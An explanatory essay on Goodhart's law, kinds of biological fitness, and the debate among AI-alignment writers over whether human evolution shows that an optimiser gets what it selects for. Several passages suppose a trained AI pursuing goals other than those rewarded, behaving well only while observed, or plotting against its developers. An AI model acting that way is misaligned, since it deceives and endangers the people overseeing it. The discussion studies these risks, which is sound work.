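# When an outcome matches a goal by luck: proxy objectives, side effects and the case of evolution

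## The question and the ideas it needs

An optimiser is a process or system that searches among possibilities and keeps those that score higher on some criterion. Examples include software that tunes a web page for clicks and a farmer's practice of breeding only from the best milkers. Many writers also count natural selection. An optimiser's objective is the criterion it actually uses to keep or reject possibilities. Whoever set up the optimiser usually wants something from it. This is the designer's interest, and it may differ from the objective. Sometimes the two differ but the results still satisfy the designer's interest, and people then disagree about whether the designer succeeded or got lucky.

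Suppose a video service builds a recommender, a program that picks the next video for each user. The program tries different picks and keeps those that make people watch longer. Long Korean drama series turn out to do this very well. After a year of subtitled episodes, many users can follow Korean without the subtitles. The service's founders are delighted, because they always hoped it would teach people something.

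It is easy to run three claims about this case together:

- The optimiser met its own objective. (Viewing time rose.)
- The outcome satisfies the designer's interest. (The founders wanted users to learn, and users learned.)
- The outcome satisfies that interest because something in the process aimed at it.

We can settle the claim about the objective with viewing logs and the claim about the interest with a Korean test, but neither is much help with the claim about aiming. For that, we need to know what the recommender kept and why. In this story, it kept the dramas because they added viewing minutes. If a series in the users' own language had added a few minutes more, the recommender would have kept that series instead, and nobody would have learned any Korean.

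### Proxies and side effects

A proxy is an objective that a designer uses in place of the real interest, expecting the two to go together. Suppose the firm's engineers had found that people who watch more subtitled video do better on language tests, and had therefore set the recommender to maximise subtitled minutes. The program would still measure only minutes, but the founders' interest in learning would have shaped what the program kept, because that interest guided the engineers' choice of measure.

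A side effect is a result of optimisation that did not affect what the optimiser kept or rejected. In the original story, the learning is a side effect. Viewing time is a proxy there too, but for advertising income, so a single objective can be a proxy for one of a firm's interests and unrelated to another. Side effects can be welcome or unwelcome, and foreseen or unforeseen by the designer. A match between an outcome and an interest is coincidental when nothing in the process favoured the outcome for satisfying that interest.

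At the end of the year, the two versions of the firm might have the same users with the same level of Korean, and differ only in how they got there.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can stop tracking its goal once people use it for control. In the early 1970s central banks that wanted to control inflation began to steer by the quantity of money in the economy. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with incomes, and hence with prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures that the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart, who recounts this in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), remarked at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any statistical regularity people have noticed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and named the remark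 after himself. The entry calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The conference paper, which survives as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, deals with Britain, where the authorities had adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971 and had trouble running it. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

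*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers. The research institute MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2018), illustrates all four using height and skill at basketball.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law. Anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. Height helps in basketball, but the best player is 6 ft 3, according to the announcement, and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good.

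In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy so far that its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, describes a mathematical case in which all feasible candidates lie inside a circle, with the proxy on the horizontal axis and the goal on the vertical axis. Among the many candidates near the centre, the two rise together. But the point furthest to the right is level with the centre, so a search thorough enough to reach it ends up with only an average value on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolating within known data and extrapolating beyond it, and adds that extremal Goodhart often comes with little or no warning.

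*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up the sport.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, people who know the proxy have a reason to manipulate it for their own ends. Aspiring professionals, for example, lie about their height. *Goodhart Taxonomy* treats this as the main mechanism behind the original law, which fits Goodhart's own explanation that a new control gives the people subject to it an incentive to change their behaviour. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models the same mechanism for prediction software that is trained on clean data, after which people alter the characteristics it reads.

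*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to counting the regressional variant as a case of Goodhart's law, because it does not resemble what the original law was about and any definition that included it would be very broad. The objection has some merit, because in the regressional case the proxy still tracks the goal. Taller people remain better basketball players on average, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* itself advises that someone who faces only this problem should still pick the option with the highest proxy score.

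### A toy model

In all four variants, the proxy is correlated with the goal at first, but an outcome can match a goal by coincidence without any such correlation. A small model quantifies the difference. It treats the score as the goal plus random noise, the same general form that Manheim and Garrabrant use for the regressional variant.

Let each candidate have a value *V* to the designer, which the designer cannot see, and a visible score

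*P* = *V* + *N*,

where *N* is noise. *V* and *N* are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. About two thirds of candidates therefore have a *V* between −1 and 1.

The designer chooses a candidate with *P* = 4, a score that only about one candidate in 430 reaches or exceeds. Since *V* and *N* have the same distribution and add up to 4, the expected value of each is 2. In general, the expected *V* is half of *P*. Selecting on the proxy helps, because an average candidate has a *V* of 0 and only about one in 44 reaches 2. But the proxy also overstates *V*, since on average half of the chosen candidate's score is noise. The candidate's actual *V* may be above or below 2, but it still has about an 85% chance of being in the top tenth of all candidates for *V*.

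Now suppose that *P* has nothing to do with *V*. The designer again picks a candidate with a score of 4. With respect to *V*, this is a random choice, so the expected *V* is 0. The chosen candidate will still be in the top tenth for *V* one time in ten, and in those cases the match is a coincidence. A designer who sees only an excellent candidate, and never learns how the score related to *V*, cannot tell whether the scoring helped.

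Bell-curve noise is a favourable assumption, though, because a higher score then always means a higher expected *V*, however hard the designer selects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. If huge errors are common enough, the very highest scores are mostly error. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it does harm.

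### Natural selection and the several kinds of fitness

Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution in passing as one form of selection pressure, in which the survivors of one generation supply the candidates for the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains the process with an example of Darwin's. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more offspring, which tend to have long legs too. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population. The process requires only that individuals differ, that the differences affect survival and reproduction, and that offspring resemble their parents. Darwin compared it to the work of a breeder. The comparison is good up to a point, but a breeder has an interest in the result, and it is much less clear that anyone has such an interest in the case of the wolves.

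Fitness is the name for what natural selection favours. Orr (2009) points out in *Fitness and its role in evolutionary genetics* that people have used the word to mean subtly different things. Three of these meanings matter here.

*Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) defines *absolute fitness* as the number of surviving offspring that an individual can expect over one complete life cycle. The actual number depends heavily on luck. In a population of constant size, a new mutation that raises the expected number of offspring by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of escaping extinction. A mutation that raises it by 1% therefore dies out about 98 times in 100, even though it is an improvement.

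*Relative fitness* compares a type with its rivals in the same population. Suppose a population has 100 long-legged wolves and 100 short-legged ones. In good years long-legged adults leave three offspring each on average and short-legged adults two, so the next generation has 300 long-legged wolves and 200 short-legged ones. In bad years the averages are 0.9 and 0.6, so the next generation has 90 and 60. Long-legged wolves go from half of the population to 60% either way, because the ratio between the two averages is the same. But the population grows from 200 to 500 in good years and shrinks to 150 in bad years, and relative fitness alone cannot show which happened. Smith and colleagues consider this a key limitation of models that use only relative fitness, because the modeller fixes the population size in advance and it stays the same no matter how badly the organisms do.

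The biologist W. D. Hamilton devised *inclusive fitness*, a measure that takes relatives into account, for cases where animals affect one another's reproduction. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* defines it as the number of offspring an individual would have had without any social interaction, plus the effects of its behaviour on everyone's number of offspring, its own included. Each effect is weighted by relatedness, which is 1 for the individual itself and 0 for a random member of the population. Offspring that the individual gains through others' help are not counted. If a wolf gives up food and has one fewer pup, and its full sister (relatedness one half) raises three more pups as a result, the behaviour contributes −1 + ½ × 3 = +½. Selection can favour such a sacrifice even though the wolf has fewer pups. Gardner (2017), in *The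 purpose of adaptation*, argues that natural selection makes organisms appear designed to maximise their inclusive fitness, but does not claim that they reach the maximum.

### The inference

Talk of apparent design invites a further step, and people often take it. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Humans have some trait T (a strong attachment to their children, say), or else there are simply a great many humans.
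2. That is what evolution would want.
3. So evolution succeeded as a designer.

Comparing the argument with the recommender example exposes an obvious gap. The premises establish at most that an outcome satisfies an interest, but the conclusion seems to be that the outcome came about because something aimed at it. Premise 2 also requires evolution to have an interest beyond the criterion by which natural selection keeps some variants and drops others. And it must specify which kind of fitness it means, because eight billion people is a measure of absolute numbers, and a type can gain on its rivals while the whole population shrinks.

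None of this shows that the conclusion is false. That depends on what success requires, and people disagree about this. Much of the disagreement comes from writers on artificial intelligence, who use evolution as a precedent because it selected hard for one thing and produced a general intelligence that may or may not pursue that thing. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue between Jacob Cannell and the pseudonymous TekhneMakre, contains three of the four main positions.

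Cannell judges evolution by its results and counts it as a success because humans have multiplied enormously. Nate Soares, whom the dialogue quotes, looks at what people pursue, and finds that they invent condoms and eat for pleasure even though they could now reason about spreading their genes. During the exchange, TekhneMakre comes to think that natural selection has no goals about the future, so there is nothing for humans to match or miss. The remaining position, which is not in the dialogue, is that a match counts as success only if the aim brought it about, so even a perfect result would not count if it was an accident.

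## The view that results decide, so evolution succeeded

The best general case for judging by results comes from economics. The standard textbook assumption around 1950 was that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that managers who cannot see the future have no way to follow that rule, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. But firms still survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever reasoning went into their decisions.

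Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be without knowing what the travellers want or believe. The travellers who are still moving were lucky, though we might call them wise and far-sighted.

Optimisers in general can be judged by results in much the same way. We can count profits, viewing minutes or offspring, but we have to guess at an optimiser's aims, if it has any. Someone who sets up a search for X and gets a great deal of it seems to have no reason to complain. Requiring that X also come about in the right way looks like a condition added afterwards.

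### Cannell's argument

Cannell applies this standard to human evolution in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Writers on AI call one optimiser *aligned* with another when it pursues the same ends. Soares and others fear that a powerful optimiser will produce a second, misaligned one, which will pursue its own ends until nothing is left of what the first was selecting for. Cannell thinks human evolution is evidence against this.

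He says the objective of natural selection is something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans, though he thinks any reasonable alternative would work as well. He gives the result expected from a typical great ape species a score of 1, and puts humans more than four orders of magnitude higher, above 10,000. With eight billion people alive, the human score is correct if a typical great ape species has fewer than 800,000 members, as every living one except ours does.

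The next step is the most interesting, and he sets it out in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* Nobody can write down exactly what human brains pursue, so nobody can compare it directly with fitness. But brains have been steering the world for about 10,000 years, and we can look at where it has ended up. Let *B*(*W*) stand for how well a state of the world *W* satisfies what brains are after, and *E*(*W*) for how well it scores on fitness. People started with the world *W*₀ and pushed it towards states with a higher *B*, which gave us the present world:

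*W*₁ = opt(*W*₀, *B*)

Hardly anyone was trying to raise *E*, yet *E*(*W*₁) is enormous. If *B* and *E* had conflicted strongly, the effort people put into *B* would have lowered *E*. So any divergence between them had little net effect, and Cannell holds that only the net effect is worth measuring.

Cannell argues that Soares's point about eating for pleasure criticises one detail of the design while ignoring how well the design performs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and Cannell thinks one that constantly tried to calculate its fitness would fail miserably. Hunger works as a substitute for that calculation and takes little computation.

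The argument is right about the net effect, but it shows less about how similar *B* and *E* are, because many goals will raise *E* for a while. Suppose a king cares only about having the tallest possible pyramid. He needs labourers, the labourers need grain, and the grain needs irrigation, so his kingdom fills up with people. *E* rises steeply, even though the king would replace his subjects with machines if he could. In the dialogue, TekhneMakre makes this objection in general form, arguing that people build technology for their own reasons, technology gives them power, and power temporarily yields more copies of human DNA. Cannell objects to the word "temporarily" because it presupposes that the numbers will fall.

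### Populations, firms and missing ruins

Many people choose not to have children. Cannell does not count this against evolution, because selection works by running many trials at once, most of which fail. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce, and if all of them reproduced at the same rate there would be no selection. He adds that a population can be aligned even when nearly all its members are not.

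A weak pull towards reproducing could shape a population's average behaviour even if it matters little in any one person. Suppose each person has a pull of 0.1, plus a personal quirk drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In one person, the quirk is usually much larger than the pull. Across a million people, the quirks largely cancel if they are independent, and their average is typically about 0.001, a hundredth of the pull. But if everyone acquires the same taste for something that gets in the way of having children, averaging does not weaken it.

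TekhneMakre also objected that most of the selection that shaped brains happened within the species, where a gene can spread by displacing its rivals without increasing the total population. Cannell answered that large corporations mostly pursue profit, even if most of their innovation comes from competition inside the firm. The analogy leaves out the shareholders, who want the profit and can remove a manager who wins internal contests at the firm's expense. Cannell's nearest equivalent for a species is selection between larger groups, which he thinks restrains genes that spread at the expense of the whole. TekhneMakre thinks selection at that level is far too weak to have shaped much.

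Cannell also cites the lack of archaeological evidence for earlier intelligent species. If intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, he argues, we should see traces of some that died out this way, such as intelligent dinosaurs or the ruins of elephant cities.

This is a weak point, because old traces are hard to find. In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), Schmidt and Frank asked what an industrial civilisation would leave in the rocks after many millions of years. They concluded that ours will leave a clear mark, but that it will resemble other known geological events in many respects. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, cites their estimate that all our pollution so far would fit into a centimetre of sediment. It also reports their conclusion that artefacts or fossils from a population more than 4 million years old are unlikely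 to be found. The dinosaurs, apart from birds, died out long before that, 66 million years ago.

Even with a better record, a problem raised by one of Cannell's readers would remain. The absence of failed intelligent species might mean that intelligent species rarely fail, or only that there have hardly been any. Alchian shows why the difference matters with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so will still be playing after a thousand years. Someone who met only those families might well think they were skilled at tossing coins. Alchian concludes that we can't infer anything about a firm's skill from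 its surviving a hundred years until we know how many firms started out. We know of only one species with technology like ours, and Cannell grants that we would not be here to discuss the question if it had failed.

Other critics told Cannell that the score would soon collapse, either because birth rates are falling or because people will upload their minds to computers and give up DNA. He replied that forecasts are not evidence, and that Soares's side could not use a predicted disaster to show that evolution had failed while also using evolution to support that prediction. He was right that this would be circular. But what people now say and feel they want is evidence we already have, as TekhneMakre pointed out, and if they want to give up DNA, that is a reason to expect less of it.

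Another reader asked whether developers who looked inside their AI and found it plotting to kill them would have evidence of a problem, even though they were still alive. Cannell agreed that observations of an AI's mental states would be valid evidence. This is a large concession, because he has written that "all that matters is the score", and in this example the score has not changed yet.

### Selection for existence

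Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, pairs Cannell's view with one that Katja Grace put forward in 2024. Grace uses a much broader idea of natural selection, which favours anything that tends to exist, including genes that get copied, memorable ideas, easily copied tools and rocks at the bottom of a mountain. By this standard, humans look surprisingly well aligned with selection. Although their urges evolved for life 200,000 years ago, they have a decent chance of lasting for a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, which very few things could do. Grace also thinks there is a large chance that humans will ruin that prospect.

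One reader replied that this is only a new name for group selection, the idea that traits spread because they help a whole group or species to last. The reader pointed out that selection will spread a trait that is driving its group to extinction, as long as the trait's carriers gain a larger share of the remaining population.

The reply is right about how traits spread within a group, but Grace had already admitted to perhaps not using the dictionary definition of natural selection. A more serious problem is that almost everything that lasts passes Grace's test, including the rocks at the bottom of the mountain. Survival is also useful for nearly any purpose, so a species might last for a billion years without wanting anything that selection had ever favoured.

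Byrnes tests both arguments by imagining a designer, a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago to have high inclusive fitness and returns in 2025. Cannell and Grace would tell her to be pleased, since humans still exist and most still want children. But people might later replace their DNA with a cancer-proof molecule. Ev might not mind if she would accept any molecule of that general kind, or she might be horrified if she wanted DNA in particular. Either Ev would have designed the same ancient humans, so studying humans cannot show which standard is right, and someone has to choose one before we can judge whether the design succeeded.

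### What would count as failure

Cannell's claim that the choice of measure hardly matters is about half right. Desmond and Ramsey (2023) note in their *Introduction* to the collection *Human Success* that humans outnumber other primates by many orders of magnitude, but they add that population is only one of many measures of a species' success. *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of ours, lasted two million years, longer than our species has existed so far. Cattle exceed us in total body mass, as a reader on Cannell's side pointed out, because we breed them for food.

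McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, a chapter of the same book, doubts that anyone will find a single overall standard of success. He thinks we will probably have to say that a lineage has succeeded greatly by one standard, less by another and hardly at all by a third. He also warns against switching standards partway through an argument. For instance, someone might cite population growth as proof of human success and then cite effective population control as further proof.

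So whether humans are an enormous success depends on the measure, but they have avoided total failure on any sensible measure, since a large, living species will score above zero. When critics pressed him, Cannell defended only this weaker claim. By success, he means that the outcome is not extinction or close to it. He would call even a future with some millions of humans a partial success, whether they had bodies or lived in detailed simulations. Five million people would be a drop of more than 99.9% from today's population.

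Cannell has a good reason to set the bar this low. He was answering people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone and who had offered human evolution as a precedent. Humans are a fair counterexample to that prediction, because they acquired minds with aims of their own and then multiplied. An optimiser can evidently produce another optimiser with somewhat different goals and still get much of what it selects for. It is also unreasonable to demand a result near the maximum. Cannell supposes that the largest possible fortune is perhaps $100 trillion, but nobody would say that someone with $100 billion had failed to get rich.

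But very little can fail by this standard. Cannell says that an intelligent species that stopped breeding and died out would fail, so his view is at least open to refutation. Every species alive today passes, apart from those on the brink of extinction, and cattle pass easily. Lucky accidents also pass, like the excellent candidates that the designer in the toy model sometimes picked with a meaningless score. This is consistent if "success" just means a good outcome, but it doesn't much help a designer decide whether to use the same method again.

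### A random draw

A reader of the dialogue put a hypothetical case to Cannell. Suppose we end up with a single AI far more capable than any human. How much it cares about human welfare, relative to everything else it values, is drawn at random from the same distribution as how much people care about having as many descendants as possible. The reader asked whether Cannell would call that an alignment success.

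Cannell said no, or at least not in expectation, even though people with just this mixture of motives produced the result that he calls an enormous success. He had already discussed a similar case in the dialogue, in which one medieval person takes over the world by magic and remakes it as he likes. Cannell put the chance that the new world would still score reasonably well on fitness at between 50% and 90%, and he considered the remaining risk far too high. He instead expects a world with many AIs, whose quirks would average out as people's do.

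This is a sensible answer, but it does not judge by the score alone. If the medieval ruler's world happened to turn out well, its score would be high, but Cannell would still think the experiment had been a terrible gamble. He is asking how often a process of this kind would produce a good result, and he can't learn that from one good result. For human evolution, he needs some further reason to think that human numbers were likely to stay high. The averaging argument is meant to supply one, but it works only if enough people have some inclination to leave descendants.

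## The view that humans pursue other things, so evolution failed

On the rival view, it matters a great deal whether people really have such an inclination, because a search for X has failed if it produces something that wants Y, even if wanting Y has so far brought plenty of X. Motives matter because they help predict what someone will do next. Suppose a shop has two assistants, one who is honest and one who steals whenever the camera over the till is off. While the camera works, both hand over the same takings, so an owner who checks only the takings can't tell them apart until it breaks.

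### Carrying out adaptations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) that organisms carry out adaptations rather than try to maximise their fitness. Adaptations are traits that exist because they helped earlier generations reproduce, and organisms keep carrying them out whether or not they still help. The essay draws on a 1992 chapter by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

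His main example is the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago calories were scarce, and a liking for sweet things led people to them. According to an article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens, foragers could judge from a quick taste whether a plant was worth gathering and processing. Calories are now abundant in rich countries, where the same liking leads people to overeat. LessWrong's entry *Adaptation Executors* points out that if taste buds were trying to maximise fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

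Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a Phillips screwdriver. The screwdriver's designer meant it to turn screws, but it won't change shape to fit a flat-head screw, because that purpose existed only in the designer's mind. Similarly, a taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes the organism want more of what it has just eaten. It exists because thousands of generations of people who liked sugar ate fruit and had children, but the sensor contains no reference to having children.

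Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on his exaggerated claim that nobody with the deliberate goal of spreading their genes would ever eat a cookie unless they were starving. One cookie makes no noticeable difference to how many children someone has, and refusing it might offend a potential partner's family.

### Soares's offers

A taste bud can't find out why it exists, but a person can. Anyone can now read about inclusive fitness and decide to pursue it. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that people have not done so. He separates three claims:

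- Humans do not literally optimise for inclusive fitness, and they regularly trade it off against other things.
- If an AI valued goodness in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good.
- AIs will not, by default, give humanity a significant share of the universe out of niceness.

Soares hopes that the claim about humans is uncontroversial. He gives some arguments for the claim about goodness and leaves niceness for another occasion.

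Soares tests the claim about humans by imagining some offers. In one, someone proposes to remove your enjoyment of scenery and art and install a module that uses calculation to produce the same useful behaviour, such as settling in safe places with plenty of food. A fitness maximiser would accept because the module accounts for more distant consequences than your feelings do, but Soares would refuse.

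A more drastic offer is to kill you and use your atoms to build something that promotes the inclusive fitness of your genes as effectively as those atoms allow. A fitness maximiser would consider this nearly the best possible offer, but most people would find it horrifying. Soares says he would eagerly accept being replaced by something that pursued what he would want on full reflection. But this is partly because he would expect it to bring him back before long, so the comparison does not entirely separate his values from his wish to survive.

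A reader replied in a post now titled *Deprecated* that these offers frighten people for the wrong reasons, since nobody trusts a stranger who proposes brain surgery. The reader expected most people to accept if the offer were instead a pill that made healthy food taste wonderful and unhealthy food taste horrible. The reader also imagined a genie who has found you the perfect partner, but this person will die if ever exposed to fine art. The reader thought most single people would still want to meet them.

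Accepting such an offer is just as hard to interpret. One commenter would take the food pill to lose weight and enjoy a longer, more pleasant life, and had not even thought about having more children. Refusals are also unreliable because someone who cared only about spreading their genes would be unwise to say so, as it would put off friends and possible partners. A real fitness maximiser might therefore refuse Soares's offer in public just as firmly as everyone else. Soares asks readers to examine their own feelings, which partly avoids this problem, but people can also deceive themselves, so the choices they actually face are better evidence than hypothetical ones.

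### Sperm banks

Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Thou Art Godshatter*, describes agents who care purely about inclusive fitness. They have sex only to reproduce, and they eat because they have worked out that reproduction requires food. An older woman looks after her grandchildren until she becomes a net burden, and then kills herself.

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre gives four pieces of evidence that real people are not even trying to maximise their fitness. Few men are very interested in donating sperm. Very many people who could raise children have sex while deliberately avoiding pregnancy. TekhneMakre is revolted by the idea of a humanity made up only of TekhneMakre's copies, hopes to end the regime in which DNA copies increase, and imagines that others feel the same way about both.

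Sperm donation is the best of these tests, because a donor can have many children without raising any of them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors. People compete much more for places at prestigious universities than for places at sperm banks. Sperm banks turn away most applicants, so an ordinary man might reasonably expect to be rejected, but most men never apply.

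The revulsion and the hope are weaker evidence, since they are one person's feelings and a guess about other people's. But Cannell shares some of the hope. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment*, he said that we would eventually want human values to separate from reproduction, because otherwise the future would be "be fruitful and multiply, forever". A critic answered that this hope was a case of misalignment. Cannell replied that he was not a species and was about to have a child, but he agreed that he was somewhat misaligned if fitness meant literal DNA molecules.

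Cannell's more general reply is that selection doesn't distinguish between people who die young and people who choose not to have children. From an evolutionary perspective, he says, these are just failures of different organs or subsystems. TekhneMakre answers that the distinction shows what the person was trying to do. Cannell is right that we need only count children to know which genes will be common in the next generation, but to predict what people will do with a new technology, we need to know why they had the number they did.

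### What success in the old environment can show

The evolution argument is prominent in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where it appears in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the reasoning. People who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection could shape their behaviour only indirectly, by favouring those who enjoyed the taste of sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same to happen with AI, because developers can reward helpful behaviour but cannot directly install a desire to help.

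Good behaviour during training proves little about the goal behind it. In a simple example, leaves score 1 for both sweetness and energy, apples score 5 for both, and honey scores 8 for both. A person who wants sweetness will choose honey, and so will a person who wants energy, so we could watch them eat for years without learning which was which. If we add a sucralose drink that scores 10 for sweetness and 0 for energy, the person who wants sweetness will switch to the drink and the other will keep eating honey.

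Soares applies this reasoning to reproduction in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He compares two theories that someone watching our distant ancestors might have held. One is that humans really care about reproducing. The other is that they care about different things and will invent birth control when they have the technology. Both theories predict that humans in the ancestral environment will reproduce more successfully as they get smarter, so seeing them do so is no reason to prefer either.

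An observation multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of its probabilities under each theory. If population growth had a 90% probability under both theories, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. But suppose the probability that men would ignore sperm banks is 1% under the theory that humans care about reproducing, and 80% under the other theory. Then that one observation would shift the odds by a factor of 80 toward the other theory.

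For the same reason, today's population of eight billion is weak evidence of what humans want, since the pyramid-building king's realm also filled up with people. TekhneMakre suggests looking instead at what people do when they no longer have to work to get the means to their ends. Tyrants are perhaps the closest historical examples, and Yudkowsky and Soares observe that most of them did not even try to use their power to have thousands of children.

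Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people have always accepted technology that gives them more of what they like, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction. They predict that parents would be thrilled by a safe treatment that replaced their children's DNA with other machinery and made the children immune to all illnesses. On this view, people like having children and families but do not particularly care about DNA. This is plausible, but not all the technology people have accepted reduces fitness. Vaccines and clean water, for example, keep their children alive.

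### Four claims about training

Much of the argument between Cannell and his critics comes from running several claims together. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* separated four of them. They concern a system that someone trains by rewarding a result X:

- The system will not necessarily want X.
- The system cannot possibly want X.
- If nobody takes special precautions, the system is likely to fail catastrophically at achieving X.
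- If the system wants something closely related to X, it will end up producing lots of X.

The commenter thought everyone agreed that the system will not necessarily want X, and gave the example of people who understand inclusive fitness but don't donate eggs or sperm. Cannell accepted most of the commenter's analysis but objected to the example. He thinks creatures do want reproductive success, as far as they are able to. An ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing it, even though biologists did not have the concept of inclusive fitness until 1964. Cannell granted that some individuals want the opposite, such as a person who murders their whole family and then commits suicide, but he could not see why individual cases were relevant.

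Almost nobody thinks a trained system cannot want X. The commenter thought evolution was probably a counterexample to this idea, because the world is so large that someone almost certainly knows what inclusive fitness is and explicitly wants to maximise it.

People disagree much more about catastrophic failure. The commenter understood Soares to put its probability at perhaps 90% or more for advanced AI, and would have put it at about 50% for the kinds of learning algorithm they expected developers to use. Humans have not failed catastrophically at reproducing so far, so if evolution is evidence here, it favours Cannell. But the commenter thought evolution was too different from AI training to be very informative. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, likewise argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding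 than natural selection.

The claim that it is enough to want something close to the goal matters most for judging human evolution, because most people care about things close to fitness, such as their children and relatives. The commenter could think of cases where the claim might be true but expected it to fail spectacularly in many others because of Goodhart's law. Cannell mostly agreed that it depends on the details. A more powerful system can also do more to bring about situations in which the two goals diverge. Soares similarly argues that the best point by some standard is often extreme, and that similar concepts can differ widely at extremes. In the circle example from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the point with the highest proxy score had only an average value on the goal.

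*Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* narrows the disagreement to how likely it is that evolved drives work only in an environment similar enough to the ancestral one. Both sides can accept that these drives were good proxies for fitness in the past and have been good enough to produce billions of people.

### People who want many descendants

Some people do seem to be trying hard to spread their genes. Cannell mentions men who work hard to donate sperm for little or no money, and a few who have committed serious crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepts that the most prolific donors and women who freely decide to have a dozen children probably count, but thinks there are very few such people. They disagree about Elon Musk, whom Cannell cites as someone on course for very high fitness without seeming to aim at it consciously. TekhneMakre grants that people like Musk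 show that something in humans keeps track of offspring, but asks how many sperm donations he could make if he really tried.

Even the extreme cases fall well short of maximising offspring. The comments on *Deprecated* discuss fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that none of the doctors he had read about spent any money on having more children, although their savings could have paid for a dozen surrogate pregnancies.

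*Deprecated* gives a more personal reason for thinking that some people optimise for fitness. During her first pregnancy, its author began to feel like part of an organism that extended over generations, and her own needs came to seem secondary to those of the bloodline. A commenter replied that someone who cared about inclusive fitness would have felt this way before the pregnancy. A first cousin has a relatedness of one eighth and a child one half, so a cousin's reproduction should already have mattered to her a quarter as much as her child's would. A strong new attachment that starts with pregnancy looks like an adaptation for looking after one's own children. She later withdrew the post's main claim, saying she had used "optimiser" in a looser, everyday sense.

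### Small families before modern contraception

Kaj Sotala raises a more serious objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He doubts that fitness was ever the target. He also points out that a desire for sex was never enough by itself, because a baby needs years of care and people had to want to keep their children alive. Parents could always limit their families by infanticide or neglect. He therefore disputes the common story that evolution gave humans a desire for sex, which produced children until modern contraception broke the connection.

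He takes his examples from *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children, because small children were an enormous burden on parents who had to keep moving through dangerous jungle. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed only three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Farming families, whose children soon become useful workers, tend to be larger.

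Sotala concludes that selection gave people many desires, including for sex, children and making art, and some way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. Foragers, for example, end up with fewer children than farmers. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that growing wealth is returning modern people to forager ways. If so, the weighing may be working as it always did. Most people also still want children. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any.

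This evidence counts against the view that people only recently began to put other things before children. But the foragers' restraint may have increased how many of their descendants survived. Suppose a mother who tries to raise eight children on the move can bring only two to adulthood, while a mother who keeps four can bring up three. Selection would favour the smaller family. In a rich country nearly all eight would survive, so the same preference for four would leave the mother with about four fewer surviving children. The same motives that raised the forager's fitness would lower hers, as with the taste for sugar.

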